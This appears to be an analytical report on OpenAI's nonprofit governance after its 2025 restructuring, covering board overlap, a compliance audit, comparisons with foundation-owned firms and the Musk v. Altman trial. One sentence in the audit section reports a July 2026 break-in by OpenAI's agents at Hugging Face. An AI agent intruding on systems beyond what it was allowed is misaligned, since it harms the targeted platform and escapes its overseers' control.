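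Christiano's appointment changed the balance less than OpenAI had first suggested. The California Attorney General had OpenAI promise that "at least one current" nonprofit director would join Kolter in serving only the nonprofit, and OpenAI's own account said that a second Foundation director would "transition" to that role. Read literally, this meant a sitting director would leave the company's board, leaving two of eight Foundation directors off it. Instead, OpenAI put two new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, on both boards in July and then added Christiano to the Foundation's board alone, so two of eleven Foundation directors are now off the company's board. Delaware asked only for two directors who do not serve on the company's board, so OpenAI has clearly met Delaware's requirement.

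Dismissing the chief executive is the hardest test of the nonprofit's control, because its board fired Sam Altman in 2023 and could not make it last. A simple majority of that board used to be enough. Bylaws adopted in October 2025 instead require the votes of two-thirds of the company's nonemployee directors, according to the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks, which relayed trial analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor. The company now has nine directors, and Altman is the only employee among them, so dismissing him would take six of the other eight, and any three could block it.

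The Foundation could get around this rule by replacing the company's directors with people willing to dismiss Altman. If its board decides by simple majority, that also takes six votes, but Kolter and Christiano could cast two of them. The other four would have to come from colleagues who also sit on the company's board and might have to vote to remove themselves from it. Axios wrote in 2025 that Altman had made it extremely unlikely that he would be dismissed again, because he now had much tighter control of the nonprofit's board. A former employee told Obsolete that a supermajority of the directors were loyal to him, while OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta that the board was stronger than ever. Outsiders can't check any of these descriptions, but the number of votes needed makes removal difficult even for a board with no special loyalty to Altman.

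Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, testified in 2026 that doubts had grown about whether the nonprofit's board was exercising meaningful oversight of the for-profit arm, Piedmont Exedra reported. She said the directors could not be confident that what Altman told them was true. The nonprofit's authority over the whole business was therefore weaker in practice than its legal description implied. This means the nonprofit gave up less in 2025 than that description would imply, but it also suggests that the nonprofit will need people and information to use the narrower powers it kept.

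So far the Foundation seems to have few people for this work. Not For Private Gain (2026), in a September audit, found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help its directors oversee the company. Its first full-time hires came in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and their announced roles were in grantmaking and general operations. It had no chief executive. The Safety and Security Committee consisted of part-time directors supervising a company with thousands of employees.

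At the Musk trial, a lawyer asked Taylor whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research. He said that the company did the research and ensured safety, and that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". Leaving the research to the company is reasonable, since a second laboratory inside the Foundation would duplicate work. But his description of the nonprofit is hard to reconcile with the restructuring agreements, which give the Foundation the final say on safety. In October 2026, the OpenAI Foundation's home page similarly presented programmes in life sciences, AI resilience and civil society, and did not mention overseeing the company.

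Kolter testified, however, that his committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no resistance. A committee can therefore use its powers without a large staff, at least when management agrees.

### The first year of compliance

The 2026 audit checked 20 commitments one by one. Its verdicts were as follows:

| Verdict in September 2026 | Commitments | Examples |
|---|---|---|
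| Compliant | 5 | Class N control, identical missions, publication of the Charter |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Meetings with the attorney general, training for directors |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers and others |
| Uncertain | 1 | Independent committees and conflict-of-interest policies |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | The mission-only rule, support for the nonprofit, independent directors |
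| Too early to judge | 2 | A second nonprofit-only director, the annual report |

The audit established no definite breach, and Christiano's appointment has since settled one of the two open items. The doubts about the mission-only rule come mainly from safety incidents, especially the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI platform Hugging Face. An incident can show that the company's precautions failed, but not that its directors considered profit when choosing them. The agreement that sets out what support the company must give the nonprofit is private, so the auditors inferred a shortage from the missing staff.

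Whether most of the directors are independent depends on the definition. Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, so a majority is independent in a narrow sense. But the board decides for itself which outside relationships compromise a director's judgement, and the auditors judged most directors to be entangled with OpenAI's business. Vélez and Vince, for example, run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers.

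The *OpenAI Report Card*, published around the first anniversary of the restructuring, was harsher. It concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent, and that nobody could realistically have expected overlapping boards to put the mission ahead of profit. It called Christiano's appointment the "bare minimum". But the attorneys general had accepted the overlap when they signed the agreements, so the complaint about overlap is at least as much about the agreements as about OpenAI's compliance with them.

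The attorneys general have more information than either group of critics. In its *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), the California Department of Justice said that it had secured concessions to protect charitable assets and prioritise safety. Bonta promised to watch the company closely, and by July 2026 his office had confirmed to EyesOnOpenAI that an investigation of OpenAI was continuing. The regular meetings may show his staff in detail how the Foundation uses its powers, but nothing about those meetings is public, so the people the charity exists to benefit cannot check.

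The annual mission report was supposed to let the public judge OpenAI's progress toward its mission. The agreement requires a report "at least annually" without naming a date, but the natural deadline was late October 2026, and OpenAI does not appear to have published one by early December. Although the delay is only a few weeks, it leaves the public without the one document in which OpenAI must account for that progress while the company prepares to sell them shares.

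## What do other companies owned by foundations show?

Foundations control some of Europe's most durable companies, including Novo Nordisk, Carlsberg and Rolex. They show that a charity can control a large, profitable company for generations, sometimes with less than a third of the company's shares. There is much less evidence that a charity can make a company give up profit to benefit the public, which OpenAI's Foundation may one day have to do.

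### Why charities control companies

Most charities that own a business could sell it and invest the proceeds more safely. In *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*, Eldar and Ørberg (2026) asked why some keep control instead. Many want a steady income for their grants, and their businesses, which Eldar and Ørberg call income-generating, can pursue profit much as competitors do. Others want the business itself to behave differently, for example by hiring people other firms turn away or by developing a technology responsibly. These businesses are called socially oriented.

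A company meant to earn income for a charity drifts when it keeps profits that should reach the charity's beneficiaries, while a company with a social purpose drifts when it neglects that purpose. The hybrids that Ebrahim and colleagues described drift in the same ways. Eldar and Ørberg think a company is most likely to neglect its purpose when outside investors finance it, because the charity's votes count for less if the business cannot continue without the investors' money.

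They class OpenAI before October 2025 as socially oriented, and write that the restructuring appears to move it towards the income-generating type. If they are right, the Foundation's job is shifting from steering AGI to spending what AGI earns, which is close to what critics mean by drift. But the Foundation kept its power to halt a model, so formally it has both jobs. Novo Nordisk is useful evidence about raising money for charity, while Mozilla and Ben & Jerry's are more useful as evidence about holding a business to a purpose.

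### Novo Nordisk

Novo Nordisk is the Danish drug company that makes insulin and the weight-loss drug Wegovy. Foundations have owned it or its predecessors since the 1920s. The Novo Nordisk Foundation now holds its stake through an investment company, Novo Holdings, which has 28.1% of the shares but 77.3% of the votes because its A shares each carry ten times the votes of an ordinary share. The Foundation's economic stake is about as large as the OpenAI Foundation's was at the restructuring, and with the extra votes it has been enough for firm control.

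In the Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Articles of Association*, the first object is "to provide a stable basis for the commercial and research activities" of Novo Nordisk and its sister company Novonesis. The others are to support medical research, hospital research on diabetes in Denmark, and other scientific, humanitarian and social purposes. The articles protect these objects and the Foundation's control in several ways:

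- The Foundation must stop its investment company from selling A shares in Novo Nordisk.
- It must vote against narrowing the company's objects unless two-thirds of its own board and the Danish regulators approve.
- It can change its own objects only by a unanimous vote of its board.
- It may give up control, for instance in a merger, only if its board considers this necessary to keep the business internationally competitive. Two-thirds of the board must agree, and so must the Danish foundation authority.

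OpenAI's Foundation has looser rules, since its board can give up its Class N shares without a regulator's consent. Yet even the Danish articles permit giving up control for commercial reasons, which OpenAI also cited when it argued for changing its own structure.

The Foundation made philanthropic grants and investments of DKK 11.8 billion (about €1.6 billion) in 2025, according to a presentation by its chair (Sørensen, 2026). That was 1.7% of its total assets of DKK 694 billion. The share is modest, but the Foundation's beneficiaries receive money every year while the company continues to grow, so the arrangement works by Eldar and Ørberg's standard.

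In late 2025 the Foundation showed how much power it had over Novo Nordisk. The company had lost ground to its American rival Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs, and its share price had more than halved since mid-2024. The company's board wanted to add a few members and otherwise keep continuity, but the Foundation wanted a faster and more thorough change. In October the chair, Helge Lund, and six other independent directors announced that they would leave. In November shareholders elected Lars Rebien Sørensen, the Foundation's chair and a former chief executive of the company, to chair the company as well. Most resolutions need only a simple majority, according to Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance*, so the Foundation could have carried the vote alone.

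So a foundation with 28% of the capital can replace a company's directors even when they disagree. But the Novo Nordisk Foundation acted because the business was falling behind and it wanted the company to compete harder. Nobody had accused the departing directors of straying from a charitable purpose. Novo Nordisk is also a respectable precedent for OpenAI having the same people lead a foundation and its company, though Sørensen's two roles rarely conflict, because higher profits pay for more grants.

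### What researchers have measured

Denmark has enough foundation-owned companies to study statistically, and the economist Steen Thomsen has done much of that work. *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (Thomsen, 1996) used the accounts of the country's 300 largest companies from 1982 to 1992 and found that foundation-owned companies performed slightly better than those owned by individuals or dispersed shareholders. This was surprising because economists generally expect foundations to supervise managers less closely, since nobody on a foundation's board gets richer when the company does well.

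*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), by Thomsen and colleagues, found that foundation-owned Danish companies changed owners less often than others, replaced their managers less often and borrowed less. They were also more likely to survive and scored higher on an index of long-term decision-making.

In a study of 113 foundation-owned Danish companies between 2003 and 2008, Henry Hansmann and Thomsen found that companies did better when the foundation's leadership was more separate from the company's. They suggested that distance helps a foundation's directors judge the business as an outside owner would. OpenAI did the opposite and gave its two boards mostly the same members.

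These results may partly reflect which companies foundations come to own. A founder usually leaves a foundation a business that has already succeeded, so its later survival may owe as much to the business as to its owner. Low debt and long-serving managers can be signs of patience or of complacency. Interested parties also fund some of this research. The Carlsberg Foundation's *Long-Term Ownership and Value Creation in Enterprise Foundations* describes an international project supported by the foundation, which itself controls a brewer. That does not make the findings wrong, and the 1996 result was not what theory predicted.

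Profit, survival and stable ownership don't measure service to the public, which is the bigger problem with applying this research to OpenAI. Hwang and Lund (2025), in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, argue that nonprofit-owned businesses succeed without shareholder control because of their purpose. Eldar and Ørberg doubt that companies such as IKEA and Carlsberg are unusually purposeful. They found that staff on the website Glassdoor rated IKEA 3.8 and the retailer Target 3.6, but Carlsberg 3.7 and its rival Heineken 4.3. The companies' climate targets were similar. This comparison covers only two pairs of companies, so it proves little. Eldar and Ørberg also acknowledge a 2025 study in which foundation-controlled companies had high scores for environmental and social conduct, though they question what such scores measure. The Danish research therefore supports the claim that foundations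 are patient owners, but it doesn't yet show that they make companies behave better.

### Mozilla

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser, is closer to OpenAI because its purpose concerns the product itself. The Mozilla Foundation is a charity that promotes an open, accessible and secure internet. In 2005 it moved Firefox's development into a taxable company, the Mozilla Corporation, so that it could sign commercial deals without endangering its tax exemption. The Foundation owns the whole company, so no outside investor can demand a return.

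Mozilla still depends on Google, which pays to be the default search engine in Firefox. In 2025 Mozilla's finance chief, Eric Muhlheim, testified that Firefox brought in about 90% of the company's revenue and that about 85% of that came from Google. Google therefore supplied roughly three-quarters of the company's revenue.

Muhlheim testified in a case where a federal judge had already ruled that Google held an illegal monopoly in search. The US government wanted to ban payments like the ones Mozilla received. Mozilla opposed the ban, even though it meant a charity that exists to keep the web open was defending a monopolist's payments. Its reason was serious, because losing the money might have ended Firefox and left Google's own browser with one fewer independent competitor. In September 2025 the judge allowed the payments to continue but barred exclusive deals.

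Mozilla has tried to find other income, with limited success. It blamed the company's lower revenue in 2023 on falling payments from search partners and a decline in display advertising. gHacks' *Firefox-maker Mozilla's boosted revenue significantly in 2023* (2024) reported that spending rose by $71 million that year to $496 million, and that income from subscriptions and advertising fell steeply.

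The company cut about 320 jobs in 2020 and about 60 more in early 2024. Owning a large business did not protect the Foundation's own programmes. Later in 2024 the Foundation laid off 30% of its staff and closed its advocacy division. In 2023 it had received $18.6 million from the company and other Mozilla businesses, less than 4% of what Mozilla as a whole spent.

Mozilla's search for income has also strained its reputation for protecting privacy. In 2024 it bought Anonym, a company that measures how well advertisements work while limiting what advertisers learn about individuals. Mozilla then tested a similar system in Firefox, switched on by default, and a European privacy group filed a complaint. In early 2025 Mozilla removed from its website a promise never to sell users' data, explaining that some laws define a sale very broadly. By adopting more private advertising, Mozilla may be honestly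 trying to improve an industry it cannot abolish. But it changed its position when it badly needed new revenue, so its motives are hard to separate.

Mozilla has since made AI central to its plans. It invites supporters to "do for AI what we did for the web" and presents open, decentralised AI as the alternative to a few large companies (Mozilla, 2025). This broader account of its identity resembles what Grimes and colleagues call abstracting. But the new work fits the old purpose, because people increasingly reach the internet through AI.

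On balance, the Foundation has kept Mozilla recognisably committed to its purpose for two decades. Firefox is still open source and still runs on its own engine instead of Google's. But its share of web browsing has fallen from roughly 30% around 2010 to a few per cent, so Mozilla has lost much of its influence over the web. OpenAI's leaders could fairly cite this decline to support their view that a mission-driven developer must stay near the front of the field. Critics could reply that relying on commercial income made Mozilla less independent even without shareholders, and OpenAI depends on far more outside money.

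### Ben & Jerry's

The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's was not owned by a foundation, but it tried to give directors with a social mission power over a profit-seeking owner. When Unilever bought it in 2000, the two companies agreed that nine of Ben & Jerry's eleven directors would be independent and would choose their own successors. The board would protect the company's social mission and brand, while Unilever controlled finance and operations.

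Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, treat what followed as a warning about OpenAI. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, has served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes they discuss.

For about twenty years the board and Unilever settled their disagreements privately. According to the board, its objections in 2008 led Unilever to drop plans to close a Vermont factory. But in July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would end sales of its ice cream in the occupied Palestinian territories and would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Israeli law barred the licensee from refusing to sell in particular places, so in practice the board could end those sales only by leaving Israel altogether. At least half a dozen US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and lawsuits followed. In June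 2022, against the board's wishes, Unilever gave the licensee the rights to make and sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories indefinitely.

Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble", meaning that the directors harmed investors and also set back their own mission. They blame the design, because a goal such as benefiting society is too open-ended to tie to anyone's pay, and directors who choose their own successors answer to nobody. They argue that such directors may resist investors too much, as well as too little, which is what critics usually fear. They count OpenAI's dismissal of Altman in 2023 as another example, because it nearly destroyed the company and most of the directors who had voted for it ended up leaving the board.

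The evidence is weaker than this summary suggests. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the announcement, but it also published disappointing results then. Its chief executive's later departure followed a failed takeover bid as well as the boycott. Unilever could overrule the board on Israel because it controlled the company's finances and operations, so the board may have lost because its directors had too little power.

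A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that the experiment worked and that the owners are now dismantling it. It credits Ben & Jerry's with helping to restore voting rights to more than 1.5 million people in Florida and improving conditions for over 200 farm workers in the Northeast. It also says the company's foundation invested more than $70 million in community groups. Many organisations contributed to the Florida campaign, so the company's share is uncertain. Still, any judgement of whether the board served its mission should take two decades of such work into account.

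The arrangement has largely collapsed since Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum, in late 2025. Magnum limited directors to nine years of service, including years already served, which removed the chair and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. By early 2026 only the owner's two appointees were left, and former directors were challenging the changes in court. OpenAI's Foundation is better protected against this, because the company cannot weaken the Foundation's appointment rights without the Foundation's consent.

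Fried and Reiter do not expect OpenAI's present directors to repeat what the board did in 2023. These directors were presumably chosen to behave differently, and rivals could continue any project they stopped. Fried and Reiter see a greater risk over decades, as the directors and the political climate change. They admit that they do not know whether society would be better off without such directors at OpenAI. Their argument explains why investors might want weaker safeguards, but it draws on only two failures, which are too few to show that the safeguards are bad for the public.

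### OpenAI beside the other companies

| | OpenAI | Novo Nordisk | Mozilla | Ben & Jerry's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Foundation's equity** | About 26% at the restructuring | 28.1% | 100% | None |
| **Voting power** | Foundation appoints all directors | Foundation has 77.3% of votes | Foundation has all votes | Independent directors held nine of 11 seats, with limited powers |
| **Separate board?** | Mostly not: nine of 11 Foundation directors also sit on the company's | Two boards, with the same chair since November 2025 | Yes | Yes, separate from the owner's board |
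| **Stated purpose** | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | Foundation: a stable basis for the business, then research and humanitarian grants | An open, accessible and secure internet | A progressive, nonpartisan social mission |
| **Main source of money** | Investors and customers | Sales of medicines | Search payments from Google | Sales of ice cream |

The foundations that control Novo Nordisk and OpenAI have very different jobs, although the two companies look the most alike in the table. The Novo Nordisk Foundation succeeds if it keeps a sound business going and gives money away. OpenAI's Foundation must also be ready to stop its company from releasing a product that could earn billions of dollars. Fried and Reiter make the same distinction when they warn investors not to be reassured by Novo Nordisk or by the chocolate maker Hershey, whose controlling trust needs the company's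 profits to support a school.

Some foundation-owned companies work on safety. Eldar and Ørberg list DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and energy equipment, and Lloyd's Register, which does similar work in Britain. But strict standards help a certifier's business, because few customers would pay for approval that nobody trusted. This incentive is weaker for OpenAI. Its customers may avoid a model that leaks their data, but they have less reason to pay for protection against harms that would fall mostly on other people.

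Triodos Bank, a Dutch lender to social and environmental projects, takes outside money without giving investors votes. A foundation holds all its voting shares and issues receipts that give investors an economic interest. OpenAI's special shares similarly keep investors from appointing directors. But unlike Triodos, OpenAI needs tens of billions of dollars of new capital every year, so investors can influence it by declining to join the next round. The Novo Nordisk Foundation could replace its company's board without worrying about losing investors' money, because the company funds itself.

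US law is also less suited than Danish law to charities that control companies. US tax law generally penalises a private foundation that holds more than 20% of a business, but it puts few limits on other charities that do so, including the OpenAI Foundation. According to Aguilar and Bracy, the OpenAI Foundation would be the first such charity to take a company it controls public. Denmark has a law specifically for foundations that own businesses and an authority that supervises them.

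If the OpenAI Foundation becomes mainly a grantmaker, it might reasonably decide to sell the company. The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, gave up control of the drug company it had owned since 1936. Its purpose was medical research, which it continued to fund from its other investments. But if the OpenAI Foundation sold OpenAI, it would give up its most direct influence over whether AGI benefits humanity.

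Eldar and Ørberg argue that when a charity controls a company, the charity's board should be independent of anyone with a financial interest in that company, particularly outside investors. They consider this more important than independence from donors, who usually want what the charity wants. By that reasoning, the directors' financial ties are a better guide to how strongly the Foundation controls OpenAI than its 26% stake is.

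## Did the financial interests of leaders and investors drive the changes?

OpenAI's leaders and investors stood to gain a great deal from the changes to its structure, and the terms investors set helped end the profit caps. It is much harder to show that leaders chose those changes for private gain, and no court has found that they broke the law in making them.

Critics accuse OpenAI of capture, meaning insiders and investors used an organisation with a public purpose for their own benefit. People have a motive if they would profit from a decision. They have a conflict of interest if they also owe a duty to someone whose interests may differ from their own. They commit a legal wrong only if they breach that duty.

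Most of the evidence comes from Musk's lawsuit, *Musk v. Altman*, which went to trial in Oakland in April and May 2026. The jury heard 11 days of live testimony from more than 20 witnesses, according to Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging* (2026). Musk's lawyers concentrated on the documents that embarrassed OpenAI most.

### Brockman's journal and staff equity

Brockman kept a private journal in OpenAI's early years. He testified that the mission was his first priority, but he had also written notes about the best way to make a billion dollars for himself. His stake in OpenAI is now worth about $30 billion, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). That is about 3.5% of the company at its $852 billion valuation.

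The notes are good evidence that Brockman had a financial motive, but he could also have wanted a good outcome for humanity and believed that a for-profit company would provide both.

Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, also questioned Brockman about having written in one entry that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out. Musk's side could present this as an admission. But Brockman was objecting to excluding Musk, and it is less clear that he thought a for-profit company was wrong in itself.

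Brockman's journal entry raises a better question about candour. In 2017 Musk warned that he would stop giving money unless OpenAI committed to staying a nonprofit. According to Finviz's *The Idea Of Elon Musk 'Under Oath' Excites Sam Altman* (2026), Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure", and Brockman gave similar assurances. The journal shows Brockman had at least considered the alternative.

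OpenAI's defenders say that it had to offer equity because laboratories compete for a small number of researchers. Columbia law professor David Schizer testified for Musk that people at nonprofits customarily accept less than they could earn in business. OpenAI's founders seem to have concluded that the best researchers would not do so. They were probably right about most of the staff, since Google could easily have outbid a charity for them. The argument is weaker for the founders, who had chosen to start a charity, and it doesn't explain how large anyone's stake should be.

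Employees who held equity also had a financial interest in the company's rules. Removing the caps in 2025 potentially made their holdings more valuable. Brockman had lost his board seat in November 2023, so he had no vote on that change as a director.

Altman had a vote, but he holds no direct equity in OpenAI. A stake the size of Brockman's would have been worth $30 billion, so going without one is a sacrifice. This counts against the simplest version of the capture charge, that he changed the structure to profit from his own shares. The more serious questions about him concern other companies.

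### Altman's outside investments

Molo showed the court a list of Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) gives the value of the main ones at the end of 2025:

| Company | Altman's stake | Dealings with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Helion Energy (fusion power) | $1.7 billion | 2024 agreement on future electricity; talks on a larger deal in 2026 |
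| Stripe (payments) | $633 million | Has a deal with OpenAI |
| Retro Biosciences (anti-ageing drugs) | $258 million | Has a deal with OpenAI |
| Cerebras (AI chips) | $3.2 million | $10 billion computing deal |
| Reddit (online forums) | Sold by the end of 2025; worth over $600 million when Reddit listed in 2024 | Content partnership, May 2024 |

The Cerebras deal is worth $10 billion, but Altman would gain only another $3.2 million if the chip maker's value doubled, so the size of a contract is a poor guide to the size of a conflict of interest. Cerebras raises more of a question about disclosure. According to Glitchwire, a minor technology site, Altman and Brockman both invested in the company in 2017 while pursuing a deal between it and OpenAI, and neither told Musk, then a fellow director. Glitchwire reports that Brockman acknowledged the overlap in court but said it "wasn't something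 on my mind".

Helion, which is trying to build the world's first fusion power plant and has no revenue, matters far more. Altman first invested in 2015 and owns about a third of it, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). He testified that in late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and vouched for it as a good deal. He said that when the companies signed their first agreement in 2024, he was "recused from it on both sides". He left Helion's board in March 2026, while the companies were discussing a larger deal.

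In a May 2026 letter to Altman, the House Oversight Committee (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that he had proposed a further deal, in which OpenAI would invest about $500 million in Helion. The deal would have valued Helion at about $35 billion, up from $5.4 billion. OpenAI would have bought about 1.4% of the company, and the paper value of Altman's stake would have risen from $1.7 billion to about $11 billion. That gain would have been far larger than OpenAI's investment, though Altman could not have spent it without finding buyers at the new price.

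Altman has responded that he followed normal procedure. On the Reddit partnership, he said that other people were in the room and that the board would approve any final terms. Such recusal keeps a conflicted person from making the final decision, but it doesn't stop him from suggesting the deal. Employees may also find it hard to judge their chief executive's proposal on its merits. According to the report the committee cited, some employees avoided an internal discussion channel about the Helion investment because they feared their comments might end up in court.

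There is also an innocent explanation. Altman invested in Helion long before OpenAI needed power stations, and a company that uses as much electricity as OpenAI has good reason to look for new suppliers. GeekWire reports that Microsoft has separately agreed to buy power from Helion's first commercial plant, starting in 2028. Microsoft is OpenAI's partner, so its judgment of Helion is not wholly independent, but it has its own money at stake.

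These conflicts are more relevant to how OpenAI is run than to why it changed its structure. A pure charity could have bought electricity from a company its chief executive partly owned, so Altman's stake in Helion does not explain why OpenAI created a for-profit arm or removed the profit caps. The stake does give him a personal reason to favour growth, because a larger OpenAI needs more electricity. He acknowledged in court that he spends "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI securing energy and computing power, and he previously did this work while chairing Helion's board.

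### Congress and the state attorneys general

The House committee is investigating whether charities' money has been used to inflate the value of companies in which their leaders hold shares. In a letter, it asked OpenAI to provide, by 22 May, a briefing and its conflict-of-interest policies since 2015. The committee also wrote that Brockman, OpenAI's president, holds stakes in two start-ups backed by Altman, its chief executive, and a share of Altman's family fund. If so, Brockman has a financial reason to stay on good terms with Altman.

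Four days after the committee wrote, ten Republican state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine OpenAI's share-sale documents with particular care. They accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing and serious conflicts of interest", according to the West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*. The ten states making this allegation do not include California or Delaware.

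The ten attorneys general were worried about investors, especially the state pension funds that may buy OpenAI's shares. They complained that because Altman has no equity, his interests have "only limited alignment with OpenAI's financial performance", according to Infinity Compliance's *Sam Altman's Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI's IPO*. His lack of equity might reassure someone who wanted OpenAI to put its mission first. But investors and supporters of the mission both have reason to want fuller disclosure, since Altman's outside holdings could lead him away from the mission and from shareholders' interests.

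### The dismissal and return of Altman

Altman's investments already worried OpenAI's directors in 2023. Press reports quoted in the House letter say the board wanted him out partly because it knew so little about his investments. Without that information, the directors could not tell how he might benefit from deals he pursued for OpenAI. That weakens the defence that his conflicts were properly disclosed, at least for the period before his dismissal. After his return, a new board set up an audit committee to review conflicts, but OpenAI did not publish the details.

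Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers attacked Altman's honesty at the trial using testimony from three people involved in the crisis: Sutskever, former director Helen Toner and OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. Altman said there had been "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" but denied trying to deceive the board.

The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and no investor had a vote. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in the business but had no seat on the nonprofit's board. Three days after the dismissal, however, Microsoft said it would hire Altman and Brockman. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow them, and investors urged the board to reverse its decision. The directors could keep legal control of OpenAI, but they risked losing nearly all the employees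 its value depended on.

Money was clearly part of why employees signed their letter to the board. They had been about to sell some of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. But the letter accused the board of incompetence, and the directors had given employees little explanation for dismissing a popular leader. Some would probably have signed without owning any shares. Sutskever signed too, although he had voted for the dismissal.

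The directors' decision to bring Altman back could also have served the mission. If most of the staff had moved to Microsoft, the same people would have built the same technology inside a company with no charitable purpose. The episode is therefore much better evidence that OpenAI's board depended on investors and staff than that those groups acted out of greed. Microsoft gained little formal power from Altman's return. It received a non-voting observer seat on the board, which it gave up in July 2024.

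### The terms of the 2024 funding

Investors' influence is easier to see in the $6.6 billion funding round of October 2024, which was to become debt unless OpenAI converted to a for-profit company. Ebrahim wrote in Claims Journal that a conversion would give investors shares with no cap on profits and possibly seats on the board.

A company has to repay debt whether or not it makes a profit, and $6.6 billion was nearly twice OpenAI's revenue for 2024. So when the directors considered the restructuring a year later, keeping the caps meant finding billions of dollars to repay investors, or persuading them to accept new terms, while OpenAI was losing money.

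The removal of the profit caps is the best evidence that investors' interests shaped a particular change. Investors asked for this change and made their funding conditional on it, and OpenAI agreed. SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment two months after the restructuring.

But OpenAI's leaders accepted these terms when investors reportedly wanted to put in more money than the company was raising. Outsiders cannot tell why. The leaders may have thought they would have to offer ordinary shares to raise far larger sums later. They may also have wanted the caps gone for their own reasons, or given little thought to how the terms would affect the board's freedom.

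Removing the caps could have both served the mission and made insiders richer. But private gain is more suspicious when the intended beneficiaries lose something, and the charity lost its claim to everything above the caps. There is therefore a stronger case that financial interests drove the removal of the caps than that they drove the creation of the for-profit arm in 2019, which left the charity's claim in place.

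### Musk's own plans for a for-profit

Musk was an awkward person to bring this case because he had wanted a for-profit OpenAI himself. In August and September 2017, he, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever spent about six weeks discussing its future structure. According to OpenAI's 2024 account, Musk asked for majority equity, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. He also had a public benefit corporation registered for the purpose. Altman and Brockman testified that when his co-founders refused, he stopped funding OpenAI and tried to make it part of Tesla.

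In September 2017, before OpenAI had any investors, Sutskever and Brockman emailed their fellow founders Musk and Altman to explain their doubts about both men's ambitions. In the email, which came out in the litigation, they said they feared that Musk's proposed terms could eventually give him sole control of AGI. They also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and whether AGI was really his main motive.

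Altman and his co-founders lost their largest donor by refusing Musk's terms. Altman testified that they had started OpenAI partly because no one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are". The refusal fits that principle, but it also kept power with the founders who refused.

In 2025 Musk, who by then had his own for-profit AI company, led a group of investors that offered $97 billion for the nonprofit's assets. OpenAI (2025) called this a "sham bid" in a countersuit accusing him of trying to damage a competitor. The judge let OpenAI's harassment claims proceed that August, according to The Hill's *Judge rejects Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI harassment claims*. Two days before the trial, Musk reportedly approached his former colleagues about a settlement. When Brockman rebuffed him, Musk threatened to make Brockman and Altman "the most hated men in America", The Ringer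 (2026) reports.

All this makes it hard to believe that Musk objected to a for-profit company on principle. But his hypocrisy would not make it lawful for OpenAI's leaders to misuse the charity's assets, because they owed their duty to the charity's purpose and the public it serves.

### What the verdict decided

The trial covered only three of Musk's dozens of claims. He alleged that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust created by his donations of about $38 million and had unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had aided the breach. His expert attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to his donations. Musk wanted any damages to go to OpenAI's charity and asked the court to remove Altman from office.

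In March 2025, before the trial, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring because whether a charitable trust existed "remains a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She called the founders' emails "highly suggestive" but insufficient. She also rejected an argument about self-dealing by OpenAI's directors, without clearing them of it. Fortune (2025) reports that she rejected the argument because neither Musk nor Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director who sued with him, had the legal standing to raise it.

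In October 2025, OpenAI asked the judge in Musk's lawsuit to rule in its favour without a trial. It argued that no charitable trust existed, and that Musk could not enforce one because he had not made the cash donations to OpenAI himself (OpenAI, 2025). According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, the judge refused in January 2026, writing that the evidence was unclear, and sent the charitable-trust claim to a jury.

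The jury first considered whether Musk had sued in time. A claim for breach of charitable trust must be filed within three years, and Musk had brought the federal case in August 2024. He said the breach was incomplete, or that he had not known of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. OpenAI replied that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had created the for-profit arm in 2019.

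On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors unanimously agreed with OpenAI that Musk had sued too late. They did not decide whether a trust existed, whether OpenAI's leaders had breached it, or whether those leaders had enriched themselves unjustly. The claim against Microsoft also failed. The jury's finding was advisory and did not bind the judge, but she adopted it at once and dismissed the claims as untimely.

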